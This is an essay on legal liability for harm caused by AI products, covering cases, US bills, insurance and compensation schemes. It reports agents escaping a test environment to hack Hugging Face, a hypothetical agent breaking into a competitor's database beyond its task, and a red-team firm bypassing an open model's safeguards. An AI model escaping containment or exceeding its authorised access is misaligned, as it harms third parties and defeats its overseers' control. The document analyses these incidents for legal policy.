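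In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver, McGee, 67% at fault. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. The case was on appeal in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, Tesla would owe about $172 million in total instead of $243 million.

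The limits of a chatbot's tested purpose are harder to define. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. OpenAI could reply that it does not sell ChatGPT as a doctor, but many people ask chatbots medical questions, so a developer can hardly call this use unforeseeable. Under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer did not specify an intended use, the court would infer one from the product's target market and how the developer distributed it. For a chatbot offered to everyone, the inferred use could include almost anything people commonly ask.

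### A customer retrains the model

Suppose a customer retrains a developer's general-purpose model on hospital records, and the new version recommends a fatal dose. The developer could foresee that customers would retrain its model, especially if it sells a retraining service, but it cannot check every customer's data. The customer chose the data and could have tested the result. Under negligence law, the customer would normally bear most of the blame. The developer would share the blame if it knew that retraining could weaken the model's safeguards and gave no warning.

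Under strict liability, the outcome may depend on whether retraining counts as a substantial modification, as it can under EU law. The AI LEAD Act would count only changes that the developer did not authorise and could not reasonably have anticipated, and that alter the product's purpose, function, design or use. Retraining through the developer's own service would be authorised, so it would not count. The victim would still have to show that the model was defective when the developer supplied it, which would be difficult if the retraining caused the fault. But the bill treats fine-tuning as part of a product's design, so the customer might also count as a developer.

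The original manufacturer can still be liable after its product is altered. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

Tests can help divide the blame, because an expert can run the original model and the retrained one on the same cases. If the original recommends a dangerous dose in one case out of 1,000 and the retrained model in 40, retraining probably caused the fatal error. If the original does so in 35, the customer can argue that it bought a model that was already dangerous, but it would then have to explain why it did not run the test itself.

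### A criminal misuses the system

A criminal who uses a model to defraud pensioners is liable to them, but the police may never find him, or he may have spent the money. His victims are therefore likely to sue the developer. Any large developer can foresee that some customers will commit fraud. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also train the model to refuse to help, watch for suspicious use and close accounts.

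In a negligence claim, the victims would have to show that the developer left out a reasonable safeguard and that this safeguard would probably have prevented the fraud. They would struggle to show the second point if the criminal could easily have used another model. A product liability claim would raise much the same questions, because the victims would have to show that the missing safeguard made the model defective. A broader form of strict liability would make the developer pay even for crimes it had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

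LawAI, a research institute, told US senators that existing law does too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. By contrast, under a federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That is reasonable for a fraud in which the model only improved the criminal's spelling, but much harder to defend if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could give an amateur the skills of an expert hacker.

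### Somebody alters an openly released model

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't close a criminal's account or recall the copies, but it can foresee that some people will remove the safeguards, because the methods are well known. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes how the British security company Mindgard got round the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

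In a negligence claim, the victims would have to show that releasing the model was careless. The developer would have a good defence if it had tested the model with its safeguards removed and found little danger, but a poor one if it had tested only the version that refuses harmful requests.

Strict liability could be severe for developers of open models. The AI LEAD Act applies to products that a developer distributes as well as those it sells, so it could cover a free model. If the developer could reasonably have anticipated that people would remove the safeguards, it could not escape liability by calling the removal a substantial modification. A small research group might then decide not to publish its model. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that these models strengthen cyber defences and make AI more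 transparent.

A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) would reduce this burden by covering only companies that train or control models above 10²⁶ operations. But a small open model could also be dangerous, so a threshold based on tested abilities would be better than one based on computing power alone.

### An agent does harm that nobody asked for

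On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. An investigation by METR, a testing organisation, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack (cited in a publication by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

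OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, so there was no customer to share the blame. After release, it is less clear how to divide it. Suppose a shop asks an agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database to compare prices. The shop did not ask for anything illegal, and the developer had never heard of either business.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A negligence claim is still possible because it does not require intent. The developer may have been careless if its tests had shown similar break-ins, and the shop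 may have been careless if it gave the agent unlimited internet access and nobody checked what it did.

If the developer and the shop both took reasonable care, the competitor gets nothing under negligence. This is the strongest reason for making the developer strictly liable, since only the developer can change how the model behaves for all its customers. But the shop decides what the agent can access. The shop should remain liable for its own carelessness, and the developer should be able to recover part of the damages from it. Otherwise the shop would have little financial reason to restrict the agent.

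In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents of this kind. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several AI companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. The groups want a court order that changes the companies' conduct, so winning would not compensate anyone whose systems the agents damaged.

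### The chatbot lawsuits

Product liability helps people harmed by a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claim to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court was willing to treat the app as a product because the mother's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

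The judge also let her proceed against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. A company that supplies a model for someone else's app may therefore be liable for harm the app causes. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury divided the blame and no higher court reviewed the ruling.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI blamed misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms do not allow minors to use it without a parent's consent. The terms are a weak defence, because any company with a popular chatbot can foresee that teenagers will use it and that some of them will be in distress. A stronger defence would be to show that OpenAI's safeguards were as good as anyone could reasonably have made them. No verdict has been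 reported.

Similar cases have followed, and the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. On 1 December the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

State governments are suing too. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that it rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. If those claims reach trial, the company's test records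 will be central evidence.

### When one of the liable parties is bankrupt

Suppose an AI system does $10 million of harm to a bystander. The court finds the developer 30% at fault, the deployer 50% and the user 20%. The deployer is bankrupt, and the others can pay. How much the victim gets depends on who bears the deployer's $5 million share.

| Rule | What the victim collects | What the developer finally pays |
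|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $5 million | $3 million |
| The others divide the bankrupt party's share | $10 million | $6 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $8 million |
| California's rule for negligence, with $6 million of economic loss | $8 million | $6 million |

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all $10 million from the developer. The developer can then recover $2 million from the user but nothing from the bankrupt deployer. If the developer and user instead split the deployer's share in proportion to their own fault, the developer pays $3 million of it and the user $2 million. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but not to pain and suffering. In the example, the victim therefore cannot collect the deployer's half of the $4 million for pain and suffering.

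Without joint and several liability, the victim, who did nothing wrong, would lose $5 million. The rule can still seem unfair to a developer that pays $8 million for 30% of the fault, but the developer could have protected itself by checking its customer's finances or requiring it to carry insurance, which a bystander cannot do. The rule is harder to justify when a developer is only 1% at fault, and it might make developers refuse to supply small firms. Dividing the bankrupt party's share among the others is a good compromise because the victim recovers everything and the developer and user bear the loss in proportion to their fault.

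The AI LEAD Act has a helpful rule for the opposite case. If the developer is bankrupt, or is abroad and beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable for what the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. In the example, a solvent deployer would owe its own $5 million plus the developer's $3 million. This would make an American company more cautious about using a model from an obscure foreign developer.

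The bill has no matching rule for a bankrupt deployer, and its provision on shared fault is badly drafted. That provision would make each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole harm, not a portion, so a court might let the victim collect the full $10 million from the developer or only the developer's $3 million portion. Congress should settle which it means before passing the bill.

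Contracts can also shift the loss. Developers often use them to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose bill would void such contracts. The narrower AI LEAD Act would bar developers' contracts with deployers from waiving rights, dictating where and how people can sue, or "unreasonably" limiting liability for harm the product causes. The Act's rule on liability limits seems better, because a large bank with its own engineers may sensibly accept some of the risk in return for a lower price, but a care agency with 300 robots has little power to negotiate.

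### The liability bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). It would let people sue developers for negligence, defects, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. It would reach much further than the EU's Product Liability Directive because it would cover financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm.

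The bill would also tie liability to required tests. If a product broke a safety rule, the court would treat it as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complied, the court could consider that, but the victim could still win. But *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

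The incidents of 2026 led to proposals specific to AI agents. On 30 September Hawley held a Senate hearing on attacks by agents, where he argued that if a reckless product causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, thought existing negligence and product liability law could adapt, but also encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

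Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the federal hacking law to impose criminal and civil liability. Users would be liable for reckless deployment. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, as 葉 explains.

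On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make developers liable for harm by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. If the shop's agent broke into the competitor's database despite the developer's taking every reasonable precaution, the developer would pay under Trahan's draft but not under the Hawley–Murphy bill, which requires negligence.

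The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, and that few precedents show whether the developer or the deployer must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent. If the law doesn't settle which of them is liable, each has a reason to wait for the other to act.

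Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats are preparing new legislation on company liability for the next Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Can the certifier or the state be liable?

If the developer is bankrupt, the victim may seek compensation from whoever approved the product. The best-known example involves the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. After the company collapsed in 2010, many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system.

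PIP had hidden the industrial silicone before inspections, and TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to check the company's procedures and documents, not the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the products. But if the body has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all necessary steps to find out. Under the ruling, national law determines when a breach of this duty leads to compensation.

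National courts reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim in 2017, but in a later case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. A victim's chance of compensation therefore depended partly on the country where she sued.

If courts treated AI certifiers the same way, the laboratory that tested the home-care robot would probably not be liable just because it had not thought of a kneeling visitor. The neighbour would have a much better claim if the laboratory's records showed the robot ignoring people who were sitting on the floor, and nobody had investigated. This distinction is reasonable because certifiers might stop certifying difficult products if they had to pay for every fault they missed, but would have too much reason to please the developers that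 pay them if they could ignore warnings without being liable. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself.

Governments have more protection. US law bars claims over officials' policy choices, but *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows a limit to that bar. In 1979 Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old baby, caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed because, if the law required the data, the agency had no discretion to license the vaccine without them.

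The same distinction would matter for an AI regulator. If a statute required a report on 20,000 simulated days and an official approved the robot without receiving one, the neighbour could probably sue the government for negligence. If the official read the report and decided that 20,000 days were enough, the law would probably bar the neighbour's claim. A statute with precise test requirements therefore gives victims a better chance against the government than one that requires the regulator to be satisfied that a product is safe. The risk of such suits might also make legislators reluctant to write precise requirements.

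### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay a victim when a company's money runs out, but insurers disagree about whether AI is an acceptable risk. Some have designed new policies for it. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses a company suffers when its AI tool makes mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular tests. In early 2026 it announced cover for voice agents made by ElevenLabs.

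Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A care agency that doesn't check the new terms when it renews its policy may lose cover for its robots without noticing.

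The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, far less than it might owe after a major accident. Insurers usually pay for a fire in one building with premiums from thousands of others that didn't burn. A flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day, and the premiums from customers without claims would not cover the losses.

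### Harm larger than the developer's assets

The most familiar remedy is compulsory insurance, which Britain already requires for driverless cars. A legislature could forbid a care agency to operate robots without cover of, say, $5 million for each accident. This would protect the neighbour well, and an insurer might insist on a locked speed setting before it issued the policy. But a legislature cannot make insurers sell cover they consider too risky. If no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. The legislature could set the amount low enough for insurers to accept, but victims of a catastrophe would then still go unpaid.

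The state can run a compensation fund without private insurers by charging every developer a levy and paying victims from the proceeds, as the United States does for vaccine injuries and some oil spills. Victims can receive money before a court decides which company was at fault, and even when nobody can identify the model involved. The main objection is that careful companies pay for careless ones. The state could charge more for dangerous models, but it would need reliable tests to set the levy. The state should also be able to recover its payments from a company that was at fault.

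The American nuclear industry combines insurance with a shared fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must carry private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors, paid over several years. With about 95 reactors, this makes roughly $16 billion available. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to compensate victims for the rest.

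AI developers could make a similar arrangement. If five companies each promised $10 billion, victims of an accident at any of them could draw on $50 billion. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others, as nuclear operators have done through a joint inspection body since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The most common objection to Price-Anderson is that its limit on liability is a hidden subsidy, because operators do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. A further problem, specific to AI, is that a catastrophe caused by one model might make investors abandon the whole industry, leaving the other four companies unable to pay.

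Weil has a different solution, which he set out in 2024. Courts cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so he would have them add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose a flaw has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm it would not pay for is:

1/10,000 × $900 billion = $90 million.

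Suppose the flaw also has a one in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident that leads to a lawsuit. If the court adds $9 billion in punitive damages in that case, the developer's expected payment rises by 1/100 × $9 billion, which is also $90 million. The developer then has a financial reason to take the catastrophe into account before it releases the model, and it can afford the damages.

Weil's proposal faces large legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would award them without either. In 2003 the Supreme Court also indicated that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 900 times the compensation. A legislature could authorise such awards, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

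The calculation also requires a jury to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury put the chance at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $90 billion. Good tests could narrow the range of estimates, but they are weakest for such rare events. Weil's method also depends on a smaller accident happening first. If the catastrophe comes without one, no court will have had the chance to make the developer pay for the risk.
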